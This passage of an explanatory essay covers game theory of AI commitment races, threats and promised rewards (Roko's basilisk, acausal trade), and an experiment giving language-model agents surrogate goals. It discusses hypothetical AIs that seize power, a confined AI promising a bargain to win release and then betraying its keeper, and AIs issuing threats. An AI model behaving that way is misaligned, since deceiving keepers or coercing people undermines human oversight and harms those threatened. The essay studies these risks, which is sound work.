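Deciding when to commit is the same problem, with the same payoffs as in the table. Suppose each AI can either commit immediately to demanding 60 or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they settle on 50 each. If only one waits, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither waits, both get nothing. An AI should therefore commit immediately if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other will. Kokotajlo observes that such agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier.

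How tempting it is to demand 60 depends on how bad a fight would be.

| What a fight is worth to an AI | It demands 60 if it puts the other's chance of doing so below |
|---|---|
| −100 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 20% |
| 30 | 50% |

An AI is therefore more likely to start a war if it would come out of one fairly well. If war would be very bad for it, it will be more careful, but a rival that knows this will expect it to demand 40 and may become bolder.

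### What "first" means

Kokotajlo explains that the order in a commitment race depends on whether an agent has learned of another's commitment by the time it chooses, rather than on the clock. Suppose one AI binds itself in 2040 and another, near a distant star, binds itself in 2050. If the second has neither heard of the first nor worked out anything about it, they might as well have acted at the same instant. The later AI can even come first in this order. If the AI of 2040 is still undecided when it predicts that the AI of 2050 will demand 60 whatever happens, the earlier AI settles for 40.

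An agent can therefore lose the race by thinking about the other side. Predicting what another agent will probably do is a rough way of learning its commitment, and an agent that yields to the commitments it learns about may regret making the prediction. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other agent. Very simple agents seem to have an odd advantage here. A program that demands 60 and does nothing else is easy for others to predict, and it never makes a prediction that could lead it to yield.

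Roko's AI would have to win the race to commit first, even though it exists later than the donors. If they work out its threat before they decide, and give in, it has in effect committed first. A donor who resolved to refuse before thinking about any particular AI would have committed before it. But the donors can only guess at the AI's policy, so commitment races are a more realistic danger between AIs that can read or closely predict each other.

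### Commitments made too soon

Purely defensive commitments can also end in disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

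For example, suppose the two AIs have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. The first AI can use all 100, but the second can use only 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first AI 66.7 and the second 33.3, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second Nash's, they ask for 66.7 and 50. Each then sees the other as a bully and carries out its punishment.

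Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes an AI to commit before it is clever enough to foresee this and choose a better commitment. He adds that AIs could bind themselves far more easily than people can, since they might only have to change their code. One reader of his post objected that an agent would be much more hesitant to bind itself if it could do so irrevocably. Kokotajlo agrees that agents have to balance the two risks, but thinks that competition makes each of them commit sooner than would be best for everyone. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is likely.

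Two AIs could also clash because each takes time to check what the other has done. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes a case in which each AI can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Both may lock in the demand before either can verify that the other has done the same.

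Suppose an AI needs a day to verify another's commitment. If two AIs each committed at a random moment within a 100-day period, they would commit within a day of each other only about 2% of the time. But an AI that commits earlier is more likely to win, so neither has a reason to choose its moment at random. If both commit at the first opportunity, neither can verify the other's commitment in time.

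An obvious remedy is for an AI to demand 60 but drop to 40 if it discovers that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI might reject this remedy for fear that others would exploit it by making high demands. In the example, two AIs with revocable demands get 50 each, and two with firm demands get nothing. If only one AI's demand is firm, that AI gets 60 and the other gets 40. Choosing between a firm and a revocable demand is therefore the same problem as the original choice between demanding 60 and demanding 40.

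### Would capable agents ignore early commitments?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If a rival commits to demanding 60 out of 100 and he thinks 50 is fair, he accepts the remaining 40 with a probability just low enough that the rival would do better by demanding 50. He would respond the same way if the rival had made the demand without committing to it, so the rival gains nothing by committing early. Mikhail Samin applies this rule to other games, and would follow it even when facing a stone with a threat written on it, to discourage whoever might throw it.

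Yudkowsky invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. He recommends similarly doubting that whoever commits first must get nearly everything.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), thinks the comparison is misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to reach it, which programs can do by reading each other's code. When two AIs divide 100 units, both prefer either a 60–40 or a 40–60 split to a fight, but they disagree about which split to choose. Greater intelligence may help agents reach an outcome they both want, but it doesn't determine whose proposal they should accept.

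DiGiovanni's main objection is that the rule discourages high demands only if the other side chooses its demand in response to the rule. But an agent that follows the rule refuses to adjust its own policy to the other side's demand, because otherwise others could exploit it. The other side can refuse to adjust for the same reason. A threatener that never backs down expects targets to give in as a result, just as a target that never gives in expects threateners to leave it alone.

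Parfit noticed part of this problem in 1984. In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* that a reader quotes beneath Kokotajlo's post, he says that the bomber on the desert island "foolishly" did not threaten to disregard his slave's change into someone who ignores threats. If the bomber had already committed to setting off the bomb even then, the change would have killed the slave.

A threatener might make a high demand even if it knew that most agents follow Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose those agents accept 40 out of 100 with 80% probability. A firm demand for 60 then gets the threatener 48 on average from an agent that follows the rule and 60 from one that always yields, while a fair split gets it 50 from either. The firm demand is the better policy if the threatener expects more than one in six agents to yield, and each meeting with an agent that follows the rule then has a one in five chance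 of ending in a fight. If the agents that follow the rule always refused unfair demands instead, a firm demand would be worthwhile only if more than five in six agents yielded, but every meeting between a firm threatener and a refuser would end in a fight.

The dispute would matter less if all capable AIs settled on the same way of bargaining, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this. Capable agents may well converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem, but the best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with. Suppose one AI has dealt with 100 others, and five of them demanded 60. If it assumes the next one will be similar, it expects 57 from demanding 60 and 49.5 from demanding 40. A second AI, from a harsher environment, has seen 40 out of 100 demand 60, so it expects 36 from demanding 60 and 46 from demanding 40. Both reason in the same way, but they reach opposite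 conclusions because their experience differs. Two AIs from the first environment would both demand 60 and end up fighting.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he argues that nobody can be confident every AI will reason this way, especially since AIs might have to bargain over enormous stakes before they are good at bargaining.

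Martín Soto, who has worked on formal theories of updateless choice, extended this symmetry. A threatener could find out what its target considers fair and punish the target more severely the further that was from the threatener's own view. The target would then do best to adopt the threatener's idea of fairness, just as Yudkowsky's rule is meant to make the threatener adopt the target's. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to be one step more sophisticated than they are. He said that if an opponent tried this when dividing $10, he would refuse any offer below $9. Soto answered that such refusals hurt both sides, and that he saw no reason why most superintelligences would share Yudkowsky's intuition.

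Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was less sure about the AIs that people will actually build. An early AI might follow the standard theories, under which an agent makes the best response to what others have done, and get caught in a race to commit first before it could improve its reasoning. This is a stronger reason for concern than any claim about ideal agents, because it requires only that an AI become able to bind itself before it learns to do so wisely. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is more pessimistic and doubts that there is a good solution even in theory.

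### Does being updateless help?

An updateless agent can work out later what it would have been best to commit to, so it seems to have no need to hurry. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some blunders, provided others can tell that the agent reasons this way. For example, an AI that had never considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could take it into account when it met someone who used it. But if two updateless AIs both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are again choosing simultaneously. Each demands 60 if its original beliefs made the other seem likely enough to settle for 40, and the two may have started with different beliefs.

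Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a general trade-off. An agent whose actions depend on what it learns about others can respond better to them, but they can also exploit this. Suppose an AI believes that 90% of the agents it might meet would adjust to its policy, and that the other 10% have irrevocably bound themselves to demand 60. If its policy is to yield to firm demands, the adjustable agents will make firm demands too, and it will get 40 from everyone. If its policy is never to yield, it will get 60 from the adjustable agents and nothing from the rest, for an average of 54. Never yielding is better as long as the AI believes that more than two-thirds of the others are adjustable.

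When this AI meets an agent that turns out to be firm, it keeps to its policy and gets nothing, although it could still get 40 by yielding. The other agent may be an updateless AI that reasoned the same way and mistook the first AI for one of the adjustable majority.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, since they can learn anything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that learning isn't the difficulty. But the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect the agent's actions, and earlier selves with different beliefs will decide differently.

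It is also unclear how much the earlier self should know. Kokotajlo points out that if it knows everything you know now, including that bullies are threatening you, its best policy may be to give in. If it knows much less, it may make commitments you can now see are foolish. He compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad he had been unable to bind himself.

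It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless AIs. An AI that never yields wins a great deal from agents that give in but loses heavily against those that don't, and a few such losses might destroy it. An AI that adjusts to others avoids these fights but could lose most of its resources to bullies. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences would end up updateless to the same degree.

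### Committing before looking

In chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see the other throw out his steering wheel, so the trick doesn't work on him. John Wentworth, a researcher who commented on Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. But each driver has to know about the other's blindfold, or he may still throw out his wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever you already believe about the other driver. Two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will still crash.

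The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI) based on a similar idea. Its author argued that one AI can influence another acausally only if the other simulates it and sees its commitments, so an AI should think for as long as it needs and commit to a reasonable demand before simulating others. The author expected superintelligences to understand their own and each other's biases well enough for their demands to match closely.

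The post also gives a rule that limits the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each AI commits to taking 51 units out of 100. Each lets the other keep at most 49, and destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with y units, where y = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − y), so y = 47. Together they lose 6 units instead of all 100.

The extra destruction is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an AI could claim 70, hoping the other wanted only 30, and still keep 49 if it was wrong.

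If both AIs claimed 60, the same rule would leave each with 20. That is much better than nothing, but it also makes the higher claim more tempting. In the 40-or-60 game, when a clash left an AI with nothing, it should demand 60 if it thought the chance of the other demanding 60 was below one in five. If it expects 20 from a clash, that threshold rises to one in three.

In a note dated 13 April, the author lowered their estimate of the proposal's chance of working to 75%, because an AI deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine another AI accurately enough for that AI's threats to influence it. This problem is serious because an AI can hardly choose a demand that will match the other's without thinking about the other at all.

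On 16 April, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI committed to never yielding could do better by making an exception for agents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. In the earlier example, this raises its average from 54 to 58, because it gets 40 from the 10% who were firm anyway and still gets 60 from everyone else. Nobody who knows about the exception can take advantage of it. But if capable AIs all adopt it, an agent that binds itself in complete ignorance will get its way, and the advantage of committing early returns.

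The author still hoped that the rule for limiting damage would keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. A reader suggested instead that refusing ultimatums could discourage agents from committing to them. Once an agent has committed, it is like a rock with an ultimatum and no longer responds to anyone, but its earlier decision to commit may have depended on how others would treat such ultimatums. If unfair bargainers often used this tactic, others would learn to suspect every ultimatum of this kind and refuse them all. The author conceded that this might better explain why races could end fairly. But refusal can discourage an agent from committing only if it has at least a crude idea of how others will respond, and an agent that commits in complete ignorance has none.

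## Promised rewards compared with threats

Bob's policy toward Alice combined a threat with a promise, and the usual reply to Roko applies equally to both. Suppose a person's help is worth 100 to a future AI, and rewarding her would lower that value by 20. Once the AI exists, it already has her help, so it ends up with 100 if it withholds the reward and 80 if it gives it. Under causal decision theory, it therefore withholds the reward. Anyone who foresees this has no reason to help for the sake of the reward.

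People who dismiss the threat of torture in Roko's basilisk because punishment would come too late to change whether anyone helped the AI should also doubt that an AI would reward its early supporters for having helped. A benevolent AI might make them very happy anyway, but it would want the same for people who had ignored it, so its benevolence gives nobody a reason to help. An AI that felt gratitude could treat helpers better, just as one that wanted revenge could punish people who refused to help.

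Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks it about 70% likely that, if humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence well, later civilizations will spend a decent amount on rewarding those who helped. A sceptic replied that past societies have mostly given their heroes statues and prizes, and that Thomas Jefferson died in debt. Employers do pay for good work after the fact, but they do so to keep their staff working. Habryka answered that wiser people will reject any decision theory that rules out such incentives. Even if he is right, the correct theory might still imply that a reward from a superintelligence gives people today almost no incentive, because they can't tell whether the superintelligence will deliver it.

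### What each one costs

Gauthier noted that an agent has to carry out a threat only if the threat fails, but has to deliver a promised reward only if the promise works. Schelling had made the same point earlier, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, teaches it as a basic fact about deterrence. Suppose an agent wants something from 100 people, and uses 20 units of its resources each time it punishes someone who refuses or rewards someone who helps.

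| People who comply | Cost of carrying out the threat | Cost of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

An agent that makes a threat has to carry it out only if the threat fails, but it has to deliver a promised reward every time the promise works. This makes threats tempting to anyone who is confident of being obeyed.

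An AI that expects few people to respond is better off with a promise. Punishing refusers was worthwhile only if (p₁ − p₀) × B was greater than (1 − p₁) × c. For a reward that costs r, let p₁ be the chance that a person helps if the AI really would pay, and p₀ the chance if it really would not. Paying is worthwhile only if

(p₁ − p₀) × B > p₁ × r

If the AI gains B = 100 from each person who helps and loses r = 20 on each reward, and 10% of people would help anyway, the promise has to raise that share above 12.5% to be worthwhile. A threat would have to raise it above 25% if the AI also lost 20 on each punishment. As with a threat, the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise if people would be just as hopeful of a reward whether or not it was going to give one.

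Threats also tend to be larger than promised rewards. Schelling observed that someone who promises more than necessary wastes the excess, while a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, however excessive it is. A threatener therefore has little reason to stop at a mild punishment, which may be why Roko's story involves torture and hopeful versions of it seldom involve equally extravagant rewards.

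The threatener does have a reason for restraint if the threat might fail. Schelling proposed threatening only a chance of punishment. In the two-move game, the target complies if that chance is above 15%. If one target in five refuses regardless, a threatener who always punishes refusers loses an average of 4 per target. One who punishes them just over 15% of the time loses about 0.6 and deters the other targets equally well.

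### Wanting to hear the offer

In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo is governing in the Duke's place and plans to execute a prisoner, but he has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him. She refuses, and he threatens to have her brother tortured. Schelling uses the scene to show that a person can lose by being reachable, since torture became useful to Angelo only once there was someone he could threaten with it.

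A target can protect herself by not receiving threats, as a child does by crying too loudly to hear one. This works only if the threatener knows she can't hear. If he thinks she can, he may make the threat and carry it out, leaving both worse off.

Someone promised a reward has a reason to show that they have met its conditions. In Slantchev's example, the United States promises North Korea economic aid if it dismantles its nuclear programme. North Korea then has a reason to come forward with proof that it has done so, but also a reason to fake that proof.

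People who expected a future AI to reward them would want to study its design and would welcome any sign that it kept its word. If they feared punishment instead, they would do better to avoid thinking about the AI in detail, as Yudkowsky urged in 2010. Both sides would therefore work to make a promise credible, whereas a threatener would have to make its threat credible against the target's wishes. However, an AI that meant to cheat would also benefit from the extra attention, because hopeful people are easier to fool.

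### Trade without contact

Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki*, defines *acausal trade* as an exchange in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they have no way to communicate. The forum post *Acausal trade* describes agents in separate rooms who never meet and aren't sure that the others exist. Each can give up something of its own to benefit an agent in another room.

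Suppose you can pay $1 to give a stranger $10, and the stranger can do the same for you. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden distinguishes two ways your choice could be linked to the stranger's. The stranger may have predicted your choice and be responding to it, or the two of you may reason so similarly that you will probably make the same choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should pay if doing so raises your estimate of the chance that the stranger pays by more than ten percentage points. You would also pay a little for evidence about how similar the two of you are, if it might change your decision.

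The person you help need not be the person whose choice is linked to yours. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice has a strong acausal influence on Bob's but none on Carol's. Similarly, Bob thinks he influences only Carol, and Carol thinks she influences only Alice. If Alice sends money to Bob, the person she can influence, that is evidence that Bob will likewise send money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If she sends it to Carol, who can influence her, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice. With an influence of 50 percentage points, she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average.

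Finnveden concludes that such agents should benefit those who think they can influence them, at least when nobody is predicting anyone. Finnveden's argument gives an AI no reason to reward a donor who never imagined that her choice and the AI's were linked.

Finnveden also argues that an evidential agent wouldn't want its successor to make new deals of this kind. If Alice's choice of successor tells her nothing about what Bob or his successor will do, she does best by building one that keeps its dollar, even if the two successors would have reasoned alike. She would want it to repay only the agents whose choices were linked to her own when she built it. People hoping to trade with an AI's distant descendants would therefore need their choices to be linked to those of the AI that first designed those descendants.

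### Accepting trades and ignoring threats

In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky argued that an agent can be open to acausal trade without being equally open to acausal blackmail. He wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which you make every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail.

An agent has reason to refuse threats and accept good trades, because refusing can deter future threats and accepting gives others a reason to offer more trades. Both policies follow from the same principle, which is to choose whichever policy leaves the agent best off.

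But nobody has proved that ideal agents would follow it. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that a proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that when programs can read each other, extortion can be an equilibrium just as peaceful trade can, so a proof would have to rule out the extortionate equilibria. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, also holds that agents who follow a logical decision theory don't give in to threats. He calls this a strong guess, since it depends on which other agents they expect to meet. If nobody would exploit an agent for giving in, giving in might be its best policy.

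The rule also needs a way to tell trades from threats. Theorists still lack one, and a threatener can exploit this. Slantchev advises a state that wants to change an opponent's behaviour to first make the opponent's situation unpleasant and then promise to improve it. An AI could likewise start hurting someone and offer to stop in exchange for help. A person who accepted any offer that improved her current situation would agree to help. To resist, she would have to ask whether the AI would have started hurting her if it had expected her to refuse.

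### Norms among distant agents

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about how programs can cooperate, thinks people have worried too much about bargains with a single distant agent, especially a cruel one. He argues that an agent would do better to work out what many others would value and provide it, because all of them might reward it. The agent could also help determine which trades the others tolerate by refusing some itself. He calls the resulting standards "acausal normalcy" and thinks much of human moral philosophy is a rough attempt to discover them.

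Critch thinks that two civilizations could reach an agreement far more efficiently through written arguments than by simulating each other simulating each other, as in the usual account. Each agent could ask whether a norm would win the support of agents asking the same question. Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a six-line proof, shows how some arguments of this form can reach a conclusion even though they sound circular.

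Critch's main candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He compares "get my consent before entering my home" with a norm about copying each season's fashions. The first seems deeper, and it is easier to imagine aliens agreeing to it. Torturing people for not having helped you would clearly break this norm.

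Critch deliberately leaves the argument for boundaries to another occasion, so for now the idea is supported mainly by intuition. One reader objected that a very powerful agent has less to gain from cooperating with weaker ones and might ignore their norms. Roko's AI would be far more powerful than its targets, though it might care about the opinion of its equals elsewhere. Critch doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey these norms, and doesn't offer them as a substitute for making AI safe.

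### Making a deal with an AI that could kill everyone

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans is very unlikely to keep a bargain with them. He imagines a confined AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its keeper thinks there is a 50% chance that, if released, it would later give humanity half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than she can expect from the next AI, so she releases it. But she would also have released a treacherous AI, because it would have looked the same to her, and an AI that betrays her gets twice as many paperclips. The AI therefore has no reason to keep its promise unless she could tell beforehand that it would. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI that well could probably build a safe one instead.

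In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) reverses the roles and has humans make the promise. Suppose humans somewhere build a safe superintelligence and settle much of the universe. They could then run convincing simulations of societies like ours and watch what an AI did after seizing power in one. If it left the people in its world alone, and altered its own code to protect them for at least a billion years, the humans would give it ten real planets. It would have to do this before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that harmed people would get, at most, a computer to run on.

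An AI that had really taken over our world would then have to wonder whether it was in one of these tests. If it puts the chance at s, sparing humanity gains it an average of 10 × s planets, since it receives ten planets if it is in a test. It loses the use of one planet, Earth, if the world is real, which is an average loss of 1 − s. It should therefore spare humanity if s is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

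Humans could try to raise s by running more simulations. A reader of the post objected that a victorious AI could run simulations too, in which it let ruthless AIs succeed, and that it would have more resources to spend on them. Matolcsi concedes that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that simply maximizes its expected resources, if the total payment stays the same. Such an AI's decision depends on how likely humans were to succeed and how much they would pay if they did.

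| Chance that humans succeed | Planets they must offer for Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| One in a million | about a million |

Even a million planets would be a tiny part of what a successful civilization might own. Soares replied that the odds could be much worse. If success depended on 75 coin tosses landing the right way, the survivors would have to give up about 38 billion trillion planets, and they could hardly secure a single star system for the losers. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that poor. He adds that the AI should consider every civilization roughly like ours, including those that diverged from ours 200 years ago, and not only the outcomes that were still possible at the last moment.

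Protecting the Earth's inhabitants could also lose the AI more than one planet, because it might delay the AI's expansion into space while galaxies drift out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could otherwise reach, and thinks that people would willingly give up more than that to save their families.

Soares had criticized a similar plan in which humans give simulated copies of an AI a low reward if the AI betrays humanity. He regards this as a threat that the AI would ignore. Matolcsi tries to avoid making a threat by ensuring that every simulated AI is better off for having existed. But for an AI that cares only about its own survival, he proposes guaranteed survival if it hands power to an AI that serves humanity, and at most a 25% chance of survival if it needlessly harms people. That chance is better than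 never having existed, but an AI that is already running may see it more as a threat than as a benefit.

### Would the humans pay?

The "no gain" reply also applies to these humans. By the time they can hand out planets, they are already safe, and rewarding a simulated AI cannot cause a real one elsewhere to spare anyone. Matolcsi expects to feel this himself after a million comfortable years, when the trade might look like a waste of ten good planets, so he wants to commit now to honouring it.

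One reader compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and grows up to ignore the vow. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep the vow if it cost only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. The reader was less sure, because future people might have valuable uses for every planet.

Another reply was that the AI couldn't know whether the humans would keep their promise, so it would put the chance at about 50% and accept the deal anyway. At 50%, the offer is worth five planets instead of ten, and the AI should accept if s is above one in six. However, if the AI's estimate would be 50% whatever the humans were going to do, they could keep their planets and lose nothing. Matolcsi's promise gives them a strategic reason to hand over the planets only if the AI can predict, at least slightly better than chance, whether they will. He hopes his post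 will itself be evidence for the AI, but a person who meant to break the promise could have written the same post.

### Sharing between rival developers

A similar promise might slow a race between AI developers. Suppose Alice and Bob lead rival projects, and each wants the future to reflect their own values. A forum user suggested that each could slow down to work on safety. Under this proposal, each would also promise that if they won, their AI would give the other's values a share of the future, if the other had slowed down too. The winner's superintelligence could work out whether the loser would have kept the same promise.

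Anthony DiGiovanni replied with a simple model. If both developers hurry, neither builds a safe AI, and both get nothing. If only one hurries, that developer has an 80% chance of winning. If neither hurries, each has a 50% chance. The table shows each developer's expected share of the future, Alice's first, if a winner who hurried keeps everything.

| | Bob slows down | Bob hurries |
|---|---|---|
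| Alice slows down | 50%, 50% | 20%, 80% |
| Alice hurries | 80%, 20% | 0%, 0% |

This has the same structure as the game in which two AIs demand 40 or 60. If Alice can't influence Bob, she does better by hurrying whenever she thinks the chance that he will hurry is below 60%. DiGiovanni's main objection is that mutual restraint isn't the only possible equilibrium. Alice might hurry and expect Bob to settle for 20%, since that is better for him than nothing. If Bob expects the same of her, both hurry and lose everything.

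He also points out that slowing down and sharing happen at different times. Bob can see whether Alice is slowing down, but she can share only after she has won, when she no longer needs anything from him. Saying now that she intends to share doesn't bind her later self, or whoever else may control her AI by then. If Alice wins, her AI may be able to discover what Bob would have done, but Bob needs to know what her AI will do before he decides whether to slow down. DiGiovanni agrees that Alice has a reason to act in advance to make sharing more likely. To persuade Bob, she would have to do so in a way that he could check during the race.

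## Commitments that make a carried-out threat less harmful

A policy of refusing threats deters only threateners who adjust to it, and two sides that race to commit can still end up in a fight. So some threats will fail, and some threateners will carry them out. Commitments made beforehand may reduce the damage when this happens.

A threat works because of the damage it would do. If a target simply made itself harder to hurt, the threatener would lose leverage and look for another way to hurt it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the actual damage while both sides keep bargaining as if nothing had changed.

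### Surrogate goals

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may run the advertisements, which would waste her $100 and hurt Bob.

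Bob can protect himself by giving the agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what Bob himself cares about. He makes the agent mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is just as likely to give in, and carrying out the threat still costs her $100, so she loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses, she burns her money and Bob is unharmed.

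Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In the two-move game, the target does better under a surrogate threat. Suppose 80% of targets comply with either kind of threat. With the original threat, the threatener averages 76 and the target averages 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−200) = −64. If the threatener switches to a surrogate threat and also loses 20 when it carries that out, it still averages 76. The target loses only the 30 it gives up by complying, so it averages 0.8 × (−30) = −24.

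The threatener has no reason to resist this, although it would resist a policy of never giving in. It also has no reason to cooperate, because both threats are worth 76 to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly more attractive. For example, the agent could respond to a surrogate threat that costs 19 to carry out as it would to an ordinary threat that costs 20. The threatener would then average 76.2 by switching to the surrogate threat. Bob could instead make his agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could backfire if a threatener failed to notice the surrogate goal.

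The balance is harder to get right when the target doesn't know how well each threat suits a particular threatener. If the target makes the surrogate attractive enough for almost every threatener to use, many of them will have a better threat than before and can demand more. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this trade-off. In the model, the target can't make its loss of bargaining power arbitrarily small and still be confident that threateners will choose the surrogate.

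In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann advises choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the original one. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone who wants to stay alive, because a death threat targets both goals. Even with an unrelated surrogate, a threatener might threaten both goals to make the threat as big as possible. Baumann suggests that a surrogate with no upper limit may be safer, since the threatener can then make the surrogate threat as large as it wants without also threatening the original goal.

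Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. If she suspects that it is pretending, she will go back to threatening to run the advertisements.

### Can language models adopt a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models would treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a restaurant owner has declined to buy a listing in a fraudulent business directory, and the company threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The model has to say whether he should give in.

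They compared four methods:

1. **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it previously answered ordinary ones.
3. **A three-step procedure.** The model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
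4. **The three-step procedure with fine-tuned translation.** This is the same procedure, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model responds without knowing that the original threat was harmless. If it knew, it might be less inclined to give in, and Alice would then go back to the advertisements.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, so the standard instructions were to give in to serious threats and ignore silly ones.

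For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often the model gave in. They took the difference between how often it originally gave in to the ordinary threat and how often it now gave in to the surrogate threat, squared it, and averaged the squares across scenarios. If a model gave in to one threat 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time, the squared difference would be 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

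Fine-tuning produced the smallest errors, the three-step procedure produced slightly larger ones, and simple prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model, but GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, with estimated errors slightly below zero after correcting for sampling noise.

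A surrogate goal could also do harm if the agent pursued it when nobody was making a threat. Bob, for example, would not want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
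| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 points |

The three-step procedure does well here because it leaves a question unchanged if it detects no surrogate threat. Both this procedure and fine-tuning also had little or no effect on test scores in knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not have this effect on GPT-4. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step procedure made models more likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

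So even these old models could imitate the required behaviour fairly closely. But the scenarios were easy in one respect, because each surrogate threat clearly matched an ordinary one and the model could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also had no real threatener, so it did not test whether Alice would trust the agent enough to switch.

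### Simulated wars and safe Pareto improvements

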